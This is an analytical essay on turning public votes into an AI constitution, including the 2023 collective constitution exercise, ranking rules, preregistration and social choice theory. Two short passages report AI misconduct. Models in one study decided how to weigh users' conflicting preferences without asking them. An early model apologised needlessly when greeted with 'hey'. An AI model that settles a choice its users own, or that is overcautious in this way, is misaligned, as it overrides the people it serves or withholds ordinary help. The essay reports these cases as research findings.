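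Short and colleagues distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones, meaning options that researchers expect to serve the same purpose equally well. Two ways of smoothing small counts may be equivalent. Overall agreement and the minimum rule are both defensible but not equivalent, because they measure different things. A convener should therefore report inclusion frequencies for each score separately as well as for all scores together. A single average alone would mix the effects of technical settings with those of value choices.

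The protocol cannot test some effects of the procedure, and a convener would have to run a second exercise to test them. Resampling shows the effect of sampling noise, but it cannot supply votes from people whom the convener screened out or votes that a different routing formula would have collected. Removing a seed frees its place on the list, but it does not remove the statements that the seed inspired or restore participants' proposals that moderators deleted as duplicates of it.

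Because Huang and colleagues published the votes and code, an outside analyst could carry out steps 3 to 5 on the 2023 exercise. The analyst would already know the result, so they should ask other people to suggest the options.

### Six statements and five rules

An invented example shows what the protocol can reveal. Three blocs of voters, A, B and C, make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the participants. Everyone votes on six statements, and the constitution has room for three. The table gives the percentage who agree with each statement.

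| Statement | A | B | C | B and C merged | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| S2 | 99 | 90 | 50 | 74 | 86.5 |
| S3 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| S4 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 87.5 |
| S5 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| S6 | 90 | 95 | 60 | 81 | 85.5 |

Clustering software might report three groups or merge B and C into one. The merged group would have three members of B for every two of C, so its agreement with S2 would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 per cent.

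The convener considers three scores (overall agreement, the product of the groups' agreement rates, and the minimum rule) and two ways of grouping. Overall agreement is the same for both groupings, so the combinations give five different rules.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.855 | S1, S2, S4 |
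| Product, B and C merged | 0.9025 | 0.7326 | 0.7225 | 0.7600 | 0.7000 | 0.7290 | S1, S2, S4 |
| Minimum, B and C merged | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | S1, S3, S6 |
| Product, B and C separate | 0.8574 | 0.4455 | 0.6141 | 0.7220 | 0.4900 | 0.5130 | S1, S3, S4 |
| Minimum, B and C separate | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | S1, S3, S4 |

S1 has an inclusion frequency of 5/5, S4 of 4/5, S3 of 3/5, S2 of 2/5, S6 of 1/5 and S5 of 0/5.

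The choices also interact. Switching from the product to the minimum rule replaces two of the three statements when B and C are merged, but changes nothing when they are separate. A convener who started from three groups and the product rule, and varied one choice at a time, would conclude that it makes no difference whether you multiply the groups' rates or use the lowest one. Running all the combinations avoids this mistake.

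A fixed cut-off makes the number of groups matter even more. With the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, the product rule admits S1, S2, S4 and S6 when B and C are merged, and S3 misses by 0.0005. With three groups, only S1 qualifies, and S4 misses by 0.001. Lowering the cut-off to 0.615 to allow for the third factor in the product admits S4 again, but S2 and S6 still fail because bloc C's objections are no longer diluted in a larger group.

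Now suppose S4 was a seed and the convener removes it. S6 moves into the top three under every rule except the minimum rule with separate groups, which selects S5 instead. S6's inclusion frequency therefore rises from 1/5 to 4/5, although nobody has changed their mind about it. When the list has a fixed length, a statement's chance of being included depends on which other statements are in the pool.

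Resampling would show how fragile some of these results are. With B and C merged, the minimum rule ranks S6 above S4 by 81 per cent to 80. If each figure came from only 100 votes, S4 would come out ahead of S6 by chance a little over four times in ten.

### The stable core and the contingent margin

All five rules select S1, which makes it the stable core, and none selects S5. The other four statements form the contingent margin, and the convener's choices determine which two of them fill the remaining places. The convener can say that S1 was selected regardless of which of these rules was used, but cannot say this of any other statement on the list.

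Inclusion frequency does not measure support. S3 and S5 both have 85 per cent agreement overall, but three rules include S3 and none include S5. S2 has more overall support than S3 but a lower inclusion frequency. Inclusion frequency is not a probability either. Four of the five rules select S4, but this does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that it belongs in the constitution. Short and colleagues warn that a result does not become more likely to be correct because more versions of an analysis produce it.

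The figure also depends on which rules the convener admits, as the next table shows.

| Rules admitted | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| All five, with overall agreement counted twice | 6/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Overall agreement and the two rules with B and C merged | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Overall agreement and the two rules with B and C separate | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

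Counting overall agreement once for each grouping is an easy mistake that ties S2 with S3. S2 overtakes S3 if the convener admits only the merged grouping, and S4 joins the core if the convener admits only the separate one.

Nearly identical procedures can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Short and colleagues point out that such procedures can create a false impression of robustness, because they repeat one result instead of testing it. The five rules in the example produce only three different lists. A convener who tests 108 procedures should likewise count the different lists and report which choices lead to different lists.

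Participants can help decide which statements fill the last places. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ends with all participants voting on all the final statements, first rating their agreement with each on a five-point scale and then ranking them. No AI model takes part in this stage, and anyone with the votes can reproduce the result. A convener could explain that two places remain and ask participants to rank S2, S3, S4 and S6 in a similar vote. This vote also needs a counting rule, but it decides only two places, and participants know what they are choosing between.

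### Choosing a rule by axioms

A convener could try to justify a single rule instead of reporting the results of many. Social choice theorists often begin with axioms, conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and work out which rules satisfy them all. People can discuss axioms before they know which statements would benefit from them.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, take this approach to the question of which options a society should accept. They prove that four axioms leave only one kind of rule:

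- whether an option passes depends only on people's votes on that option;
- two options that every voter values equally get the same result;
- exchanging the identities of voters changes nothing;
- additional approval never causes an option to fail.

The only rules that meet all four axioms accept every option with at least a fixed share of approvals. A list of fixed length fails the first axiom, as the example of S6 showed when S4 left the pool. Group-aware consensus with a fixed cut-off also fails. If an algorithm forms the groups, votes on other statements affect which group people are in, which breaks the first axiom. If the convener defines the groups by age or party, the result depends on who cast each vote, which breaks the third.

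The proof does not determine what share of approvals a statement needs. Dong and colleagues leave that threshold to the application, and suggest that some settings may require 90 per cent and others only 40. In the example, a threshold of 85 per cent admits all six statements, 86 per cent admits three, and 90 per cent admits one. People who accept all four axioms could therefore still disagree about most of the constitution.

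Many people would also reject the first axiom's consequences for minorities. A fixed threshold treats scattered dissent the same as the united opposition of a small group. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues propose a rule that lets a group of voters block an option if they all reject it and all rank it low enough. A group that makes up 20 per cent of voters must prefer more than 80 per cent of the options to the one it blocks.

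This rule would not block any of the six statements in the example. A voter can prefer at most five statements to the remaining one, so a blocking set must contain more than a sixth of the voters, or 16.7 per cent, and no statement has more than 15 per cent against it. The minimum rule with separate groups ranks S2 last because half of bloc C does not agree with it, although both rules are meant to protect minorities. The blocking rule also requires people's rankings of the options, which agree-or-disagree votes do not provide.

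Some sets of axioms are impossible to satisfy together. Dietrich and List (2026) prove results of this kind in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* for connected questions, where each person's answers can be consistent but the combined answers contradictory, as happened with the three statements about drug doses. When no rule can meet every reasonable condition, someone has to decide which condition to give up, so a dispute over rules becomes one about which axioms matter most.

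### Choosing the most consistent rule

A convener could also use the votes to choose the rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose splitting the voters into two random halves, applying each candidate rule to both, and measuring how much the two results differ. After many splits, the convener adopts the rule with the smallest average difference. If a rule gives very different results for two random halves of the same public, its output depends heavily on who happened to take part.

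The Jaccard distance is one suitable measure for comparing lists of statements. It is the share of all the listed statements that appear on only one of the two lists. If one half selects S1, S2 and S4 and the other selects S1, S3 and S4, two of the four statements (S2 and S3) appear on only one list, so the distance is 0.5.

Berker and colleagues tested the method on reviewers' scores for 119 proposals for telescope time. They split each proposal's scores at random 1,000 times and ranked the proposals separately on each half. Ranking by average score was the most consistent, with a disagreement of 0.364 on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Ranking by the lowest score was the least consistent, at 0.444. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves in every split they tried, but it was not the same rule in every election.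 A convener therefore cannot assume that the most consistent rule in one exercise will be the most consistent in the next.

The telescope result suggests a problem with choosing the most consistent rule for public constitutions. This method will tend to favour overall agreement over rules that protect small groups, even though it appears neutral. Overall agreement is more stable because it uses everyone's votes. A minimum rule over groups is less erratic than one over individual reviewers, but it still relies on the votes of a single group, often a small one.

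Consistency also cannot be the only standard, because a rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same list would be perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues therefore consider only rules that treat all voters equally and all options equally. Someone has to choose these restrictions, as well as the candidate rules and the measure of difference.

Extra support for an option can also lower its rank by changing which rule the method picks. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen under any method of picking rules that treats voters equally and meets a natural symmetry condition, although it was rare in their tests.

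*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that aggregation rules reflect different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice of rule may need a participatory or institutional justification as well as good predictive performance. By the same reasoning, consistency alone may not justify the choice. A convener can still use the split-half test to learn how much less stable a preferred rule is than the alternatives.

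### Asking participants to choose the rule

If the constitution is supposed to come from the public, the public could also choose the aggregation rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends deciding democratically how much weight different groups of stakeholders receive, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override what people want.

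However, research that Berker and colleagues review finds that voters often prefer whichever voting rule helps their favourite candidate. In the example, people who want S2 have reason to support overall agreement, and bloc C has reason to ask for separate groups. A convener can reduce this problem by asking participants which approach they prefer before any statements exist, using invented cases such as whether a proposed rule that 90 per cent of people accept should pass if half of a small group objects.

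The vote on rules must itself follow a rule. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) cites research on one possible solution, which is to look for a rule that would survive a vote held under that same rule. More than one rule can pass this test, so the outcome can depend on which rule is already in place. Suppose that 60 of 100 people want decisions by simple majority and 40 want a two-thirds requirement. If simple majority is already the rule, it survives because only 40 people want to replace it. If the two-thirds requirement is already the rule, it also survives, because 60 votes are not enough to change it.

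If a convener lets an AI model choose how to combine people's answers, the result comes without a reason to prefer it. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked three language models to recommend one option for two users with conflicting ratings. In the main cases, adding up the ratings favoured one option, while going by the less satisfied user's rating favoured another. When the request did not mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models chose an option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users kept that decision for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked the users. When the users delegated it, the models always chose, but different models favoured different outcomes. All three applied either rule perfectly when told to, so a convener who uses a model to combine answers should specify the rule in the instructions.

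### Registering the rule in advance

Axioms, consistency tests and votes all depend on an earlier decision that has to be justified some other way. Someone has to make that decision without a further procedure to settle it, and for now that is usually the convener. The greatest danger is that the convener will make it after seeing the list. In the example, a convener who wants S6 in the constitution can merge B and C, apply the minimum rule and describe this as protection for minorities. One who prefers S2 can appeal to equal votes for all. Every statement except S5 is selected by at least one respectable rule.

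This can happen without any intention to cheat, since the organisers may find one list the most sensible because they agree with it. Berker and colleagues note that an explicit method of choosing the rule can keep a powerful actor from changing it for their own benefit, but only if the convener commits to the method beforehand.

The remedy is to register the procedure publicly before voting opens, with a date that outsiders can verify. Waiting until voting ends is too late, because organisers can watch the results as votes arrive. The registration should contain:

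- the main rule in enough detail for someone else to run it, including the treatment of passes, the number of groups, the cut-off and a way to break ties;
- the reason for choosing that rule over the alternatives;
- the other options that the test will cover;
- instructions for foreseeable problems, such as a group with too few votes or a failure of the software;
- the names of those who may approve a change, and a promise to publish the original result alongside the new one.

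If an unforeseen choice comes up, the analyst can replace the statements with random codes and decide without knowing which statements each option would favor.

A public rule also gives participants something specific to challenge. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue for such rules at an earlier stage, when software selects the arguments that voters see before a binding vote. Organisers would publish the rule in advance, and anyone could recompute its selections from public records. People could then check disputed data and debate a disputed policy, which they could not do if a learned ranking system made the selection. In about 17,000 simulated runs, the share of available reasons covered by their rule's selections was only 3.5 percentage points below the maximum possible. This suggests that using a public rule need not reduce coverage much, though real participants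 may behave differently.

Short and colleagues observe that a preregistered study with a single analysis does not show how other defensible choices would have changed its findings. A convener therefore needs both the registered rule, to produce the official list, and the wider test, to show how much of that list depended on the rule.

*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can also abuse the wider test by selectively adding or leaving out versions, and proposes gathering the options from many people. A convener could invite participants, critics and outside analysts to suggest rules before voting opens, and publish a reason for each one it rejects. If the convener in the example had planned to test only merged groups, a member of bloc C could have asked for separate ones before anyone knew that S2 depended on that choice.

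## What can honestly be said about participants' wishes

Even after a convener has registered a rule, applied it and published the inclusion frequencies, people outside the exercise will want to know whether the list contains what the public wants. The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that no vote can justify a claim about what the public wants. He was writing about elections and legislatures, and his argument weakens some claims about a public constitution much more than others.

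### Riker's argument

Riker attacked populism, by which he meant the view that voting reveals a will of the people that governments ought to carry out. His argument, which Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, reconstructs in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable voting methods can give different results from the same votes.
2. No method is uniquely right. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of turning voters' rankings into a consistent collective ranking breaks at least one reasonable condition. The conditions are that the method handles any combination of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how voters rank those two, and gives no single voter the power to decide everything.
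3. The result therefore depends on the method as well as on the voters, so nobody can call it the people's will.
4. Agreeing on a method beforehand does not solve the problem. Voters can misstate their preferences, and whoever controls the agenda can choose options that favour a particular result. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened.

*Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) retells one of Riker's examples, in which scientists ranked possible sets of trajectories for a spacecraft. Two methods of combining the rankings selected one set, two others selected another, and counting only first preferences would have selected a third.

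Step 4 applies to conveners who register their rule in advance. Registration stops them from picking whichever rule produces the list they like, but if Riker is right, the result still isn't the public's will. He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

Riker still valued voting because it lets people remove bad officials, which gives officials a reason to behave well. Participants in a public input exercise have no such power over an AI company, so the convener cannot use Riker's defence of voting and has to justify the exercise by the information it produces or the fairness of its procedure.

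### Voting on separate statements

Riker was most concerned with majority cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever option wins, most voters would have preferred a different one. A cycle requires at least three options competing for one place. When people vote on separate statements, many statements can win together, and voters indicate only whether they agree with each one.

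Much of Riker's argument no longer applies if the convener admits every statement that more than a fixed share of voters approve. Votes on one statement do not affect whether another is admitted, so participants have little reason to vote insincerely. If 95 per cent of voters agree with a statement, every reasonable way of counting will show strong support for it.

The argument applies again when places are limited, because statements then compete and participants can help their favourites by disagreeing with rivals they find acceptable. The 2023 team limited its list to 95 ideas, but people voting alone on unfamiliar statements probably did not plan their votes this way.

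Riker's point about agendas applies fully here, because participants can express a preference only about statements they see. In 2023, the conveners wrote the seed statements and removed about three-quarters of the statements submitted.

Support for each statement also differs from support for the whole list. In 2023, each of the roughly 112 selected statements had at least about 82 per cent agreement. If the people who saw each statement were typical of the sample, the average participant would have failed to agree with at most 18 per cent of the statements. At least 64 per cent of participants would then have agreed with more than half of the list, because if more than 36 per cent had failed to agree with half or more, the average would exceed 18 per cent.

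The selected statements had substantial support, but there may have been no participant who accepted the whole list. Even if the statements averaged 95 per cent agreement, a typical participant would not have agreed with five or six of them. Participants never voted on the constitution as a whole, so it is inaccurate for a convener to say that they "approved the constitution".

### Do real voters avoid the problem?

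In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie disputes Riker's facts and argues that cycles and manipulation are not harmful or frequent enough to undermine democracy. He re-examines Riker's historical cases, including Abraham Lincoln's election and the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico.

Mackie also objects to the logic of step 4. Undetected manipulation may be possible in any one vote, but it does not follow that it could have happened in all of them. Dowding compares the mistake to mishearing one's wife once and concluding that one can never know what she has said. The blog post *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* makes a similar objection, that Riker mostly shows that manipulation is logically possible. A convener can act on this reply by publishing the votes and the moderation log, so that critics can look for specific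 kinds of manipulation.

Evidence about real preferences also supports Mackie. Early estimates of how often cycles occur assumed that every ranking of the options was equally common. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) says that this assumption makes cycles as likely as possible, and that if rankings depart from it even slightly, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. Mackie cites work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues showing that cycles are absent or trivial among mass voters, and that common voting rules tend to produce the same winners and similar rankings.

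There are apparent exceptions. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an analysis of polls from Romania's 2009 presidential election suggesting that majorities preferred Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu. Băsescu won the run-off by less than one percentage point.

The finding that aggregation rules usually agree on a winner offers limited reassurance about a public constitution. The 2023 list had no single winner, and its cut-off fell where many statements had similar scores. Two rules could rank the 275 statements almost identically and still disagree about which ones took the last 20 places on the list. The evidence gives some reason to trust the most popular statements on a list, but very little to trust the borderline ones.

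Sean Ingham, another political theorist, argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (2018) that populism would fail even if cycles were rare. Ingham imagines an honest election in which well-informed, decent voters happen to have cyclical preferences. If a result were legitimate only when it expressed the people's will, no candidate could legitimately win this election, even though nobody had done anything wrong. Ingham concludes that our judgements of legitimacy depend on whether the institutions and the people in them met democratic standards. Because the example tests a principle, it works even if such elections are improbable.

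Ingham also separates two statements that are easy to confuse: that the people prefer one party to another, and that a democratic voting rule ranked that party first. A convener can always make the second kind of statement about a public constitution, as long as they describe the rule accurately.

### Would deliberation help?

John Dryzek and Christian List offered a different reply to Riker in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), arguing that discussion can give people's preferences a common structure even when it does not bring agreement. Suppose there are three rules for medical questions: refuse to answer, give general information, or give personal advice. If everyone comes to see the choice as a question of caution, and likes each rule less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The rule favoured by the person in the middle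 will beat or tie with each other rule. Discussion can also reveal that people are arguing about several questions at once, which they can then settle separately.

Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers questions before and after studying a topic and discussing it in small groups. Preferences came closer to the required structure after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated most effectively. Greater agreement alone did not explain the change.

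Ingham (2013) saw no good theoretical reason or solid evidence to believe that deliberation has this effect, and Mackie points out that other mechanisms might reduce the problem just as well.

Either way, the 2023 participants did not have the benefit of deliberation, because they voted alone on short statements and could not reply to one another. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a future improvement that might produce "a more reflective public voice". Some participants in the Collective Dialogues exchanged views, but most people who voted on the final policies had joined only for that vote.

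Nobody ranked competing options in 2023, so cycles were not the main problem. Discussion would probably have helped more by showing participants that they understood the same sentence differently from one another, or that two statements they liked could conflict. Even a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it studied the issue, which may differ from what it thinks now.

### Compasses and fixed points

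Even if no procedure can reveal a collective will, the results of an exercise may still be useful. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) suggest treating them as compasses rather than geodetic markers, the fixed points from which surveyors measure. A compass helps a group find its way without prescribing one route. They call such results "reasonable representations" of the public, which respond to real changes in opinion and help people understand one another, but involve interpretation and can be wrong.

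Revel and Pénigaud ran no experiment on the effects of design choices. They demonstrate them with small invented examples, one of which has seven voters ranking three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Option a has the most first preferences, with four. The Borda count gives two points to a voter's favourite and one to the middle option. Under this method, b wins with nine points, while a gets eight and c gets four.

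As another example, suppose 100 Republicans all agree with one another, 100 Democrats all agree with one another, and the two parties share no opinions. If one member of each party then agrees with some further statement, that statement counts as the most bridging one, with two supporters out of 200. It scores 1 per cent under the minimum rule, while each party's unanimous statements score zero. The rule can fail this badly when it has to fill a fixed number of places. Requiring a minimum level of agreement prevents this, and the 2023 cut-off would easily have excluded the statement.

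These examples establish that design can change a result, but they cannot show how often it does.

Revel and Pénigaud want such results to influence decisions without binding anyone. They argue that people can give informed consent to a system of government only if they can see how it counts their views, challenge the outcome and hold someone responsible. They aim this argument mainly at systems in which a language model writes the collective judgement. Polis is easier to inspect, because anyone with the votes and groups can recalculate a score. But once a chatbot has been trained on the results, nobody can trace one of its replies back to particular votes.

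By this standard, Anthropic used the 2023 list appropriately by treating the exercise as research and keeping responsibility for its own constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* comes closer to treating the list as a fixed standard, because it grades models against the 75 principles.

The compass comparison is imperfect because a compass points to something that exists independently of it, whereas a collective will may not exist apart from a procedure. If it doesn't, two procedures can disagree without either being faulty. The comparison works best for statements with a high inclusion frequency, since different procedures agree on them.

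### Does the score measure a preference?

Researchers who measure something invisible, such as intelligence, ask whether their test captures it. Huang and colleagues, citing research by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, ask the same about their own work. They call the public's preferences for a model's behaviour a "latent" construct, meaning one that nobody can observe directly, and say that people will probably dispute its definition too. Group-aware consensus is then a measurement that may or may not capture those preferences.

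A convener can check this in several ways:

- Ask some of the same people to rate the statements, rank them or choose between sample replies. If the score measures a preference, these methods should give similar results. Huang and colleagues recommend such comparisons but leave them to future work.
- Give a random half of participants a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 70 per cent of one half agree that an AI should express opinions, and 60 per cent of the other half agree that it should not. Since the halves are alike, about 30 per cent or more would presumably agree with both, so neither figure measures a settled preference.
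- Ask the same people again a few weeks later, which separates real changes of opinion from differences between samples.
- Check whether the score changes for reasons unrelated to preferences, as group-aware consensus does when the number of groups changes.

These checks work well for individuals, who can confirm or correct what their votes seemed to mean. They work less well for a whole public, because testing can't determine how much a small group's objection should count, and someone has to decide that before there is a collective preference to measure.

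### Can a fair procedure be enough?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel offers a justification that does not depend on finding a shared will. As Huang and colleagues summarise his argument, developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. They can find these principles through a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its results even when they disagree with some of the principles.

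Huang and colleagues present their exercise as one possible approach to a fair process, because every participant could express views and vote equally. But some participants' votes affected the scores more than others'. For an average statement with 85 per cent agreement in both opinion groups, one more person agreeing instead of disagreeing raised the score by about 0.009 in the larger group and 0.017 in the smaller one, so a member of the smaller group had almost twice as much effect.

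Unequal influence among participants may be justified as a way to protect minorities, but the conveners have to explain that reason, because otherwise it looks arbitrary. They also have to justify the seed statements, which gave their own ideas a head start over those of participants.

Fairness also depends on who was allowed to take part. A chatbot may have users in many countries, but the 2023 sample included only American adults who followed news about AI. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this sample cannot represent everyone the technology affects. Even if the vote was fair among those who took part, the affected people who were left out have much less reason to accept the result.

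Gabriel's argument therefore supports the modest claim that these principles came from a selection procedure people could regard as fair, but not the claim that the public already held them.

### Do people accept a result they voted against?

One test of a fair procedure is whether people accept its result after losing, which political scientists call losers' consent. In Venkat's trial, people felt better represented by some summaries than by others, but they were not asked to accept an unwelcome decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested losers' consent directly in *AI and Collective Decisions*, with 181 people in the United States.

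Participants voted on three workplace proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and giving strong priority to domestic applicants. The researchers assigned them to one of four groups. One group first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, one explored a display of other participants' predicted positions and recorded experiences, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

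The table shows the effect of the display on people who had not been interviewed. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 |
| Measured change in support for the policies | 0.10 |

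An effect of 0.71 would move an average person to about the 76th percentile of the comparison group, if answers follow a bell curve. The effect on willingness to comply was half as large and less certain (p = 0.06). The display seems to have increased people's trust without measurably changing their minds about the policies.

The effect on trust was much smaller for people who had been interviewed. In the statistical model, it was 0.18 for them, 0.53 lower than for people who had not been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, asking participants for more time and personal detail may also make losing harder to accept.

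The experiment cannot show what share of people on the losing side would accept a public constitution. The paper reports average differences rather than acceptance rates, the topics were workplace policies, and nobody had to live with the decisions.

The researchers had decided the outcome in advance and selected the profiles in the display to match it, yet the display made people trust the decision more. Participants' trust is therefore poor evidence that a procedure has represented them accurately. A convener needs to show both that people accept the result and that it follows from their votes.

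One participant rejected the explanation that a majority had supported the policy, saying, "That's not a reason." Others told the researchers they wanted vote totals, the arguments on each side, and a way to revise proposals or vote again. A convener could show each participant the principles they voted against, with the vote totals and the best reasons other people gave, and then ask whether they accept the list.

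Nobody appears to have asked the 2023 participants this question. The voting app had a feedback form, and Huang and colleagues received no reports of negative experiences, but the constitution did not exist yet, so feedback given during voting could not have addressed it.

### What an agree vote leaves out

Even a perfectly counted "agree" answers only one question. It leaves out at least four things a developer would need to know.

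Someone who agrees with 30 statements may consider three essential and the rest merely nice to have. To learn participants' priorities, a convener can ask them to choose the most and least important statements from small sets, so they can't rate everything as essential.

Votes don't measure how strongly participants feel unless the convener uses ratings or voting tokens. Otherwise, a person who mildly likes a friendly tone and a person who fears dangerous medical advice each cast one vote.

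A participant can want an AI to be honest and kind without having decided what it should do when the truth would hurt someone. To learn what participants want in that situation, the convener has to describe such a case and have them choose.

Two people can agree that an AI should be as helpful as possible even if one wants it to write a student's essay and the other thinks real help means refusing. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle in general but disagree on how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge specific cases.

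All four gaps are largest for vague statements, which are also the easiest to agree with.

### How the conveners described the 2023 result

In the academic paper, Huang and colleagues say they want to avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the US public, and conclude that their model "seems to reflect some of the preferences and values of everyday Americans". This is a reasonable description, except that "everyday" leaves out the requirement that participants had read and talked about generative AI.

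Huang and colleagues' other descriptions are harder to defend. In the 2023 announcement, they wrote that members of the public may have "collectively directed the behavior" of a language model through an online deliberation process. The paper replaces "deliberation" with "public input", which is more accurate, but keeps "directed".

"Influenced" would have been better, because the conveners also decided how strongly the constitution would affect the model. Early versions were so cautious that one answered the greeting "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. The team made a sensible fix without involving the public. They gave less weight to the training data about harmlessness, which is where the constitution had its effect.

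The paper and the announcement both describe the public principles as largely "self-generated", meaning participants did not take them from existing publications. This description leaves out the principles that came from the conveners' seed statements, some of which drew on Anthropic's own constitution.

The paper's suggestion that public participation could overcome partisan divides also goes too far, because Huang and colleagues did not compare votes by party. Their data support the narrower claim that two groups formed from voting patterns agreed on many of the same sentences.

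### From "most agreed" to "the public wants this"

The table orders claims roughly from the easiest to justify to the hardest.

| Claim | What it needs | Support from the 2023 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the people who voted on this sentence agreed with it | The original wording, the number of votes and the treatment of passes | Yes, for every selected statement |
| Most participants would agree with it | Random selection of who sees it, or a correction for uneven routing | Probably, because the majorities were large |
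| Opinion groups that often disagree both accept it | Each group's size and agreement rate, and groups that stay similar when recalculated | Partly, because the smaller group cast few votes per statement |
| Most US adults would agree with it | A representative sample without a filter for interest in AI, a margin of error and a test with reversed wording | Only suggestive |
| It belongs on the list under any reasonable rule | A high inclusion frequency across procedures chosen in advance | Not tested |
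| Participants endorse the constitution | A vote on the final wording and the whole list, preferably against an alternative | Not asked |
| Participants want a model to behave this way | Their judgements of specific cases, including conflicts between principles | Not asked |
| The public wants this | All of the above, plus evidence of priorities, time to consider the issues and similar results when repeated | No |

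Riker's argument allows the last claim for some sentences. If 95 per cent of a representative sample rejected cruelty by an AI under several wordings, even after discussion, it would be pedantic to deny that the public wants this. The claim is much harder to defend for a list of 75 principles, because the selection, the wording and the balance between principles all depend on choices that the votes do not settle. Even a convener with strong evidence for the whole list should name the procedure along with the result.

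An accurate short description of the 2023 exercise might read: "About 1,000 US adults who followed news about AI voted on statements that they and the organisers had written. We selected statements with high agreement in two opinion groups, limited the list to the length of Anthropic's own, and merged and reworded them. Participants did not vote on the final text."
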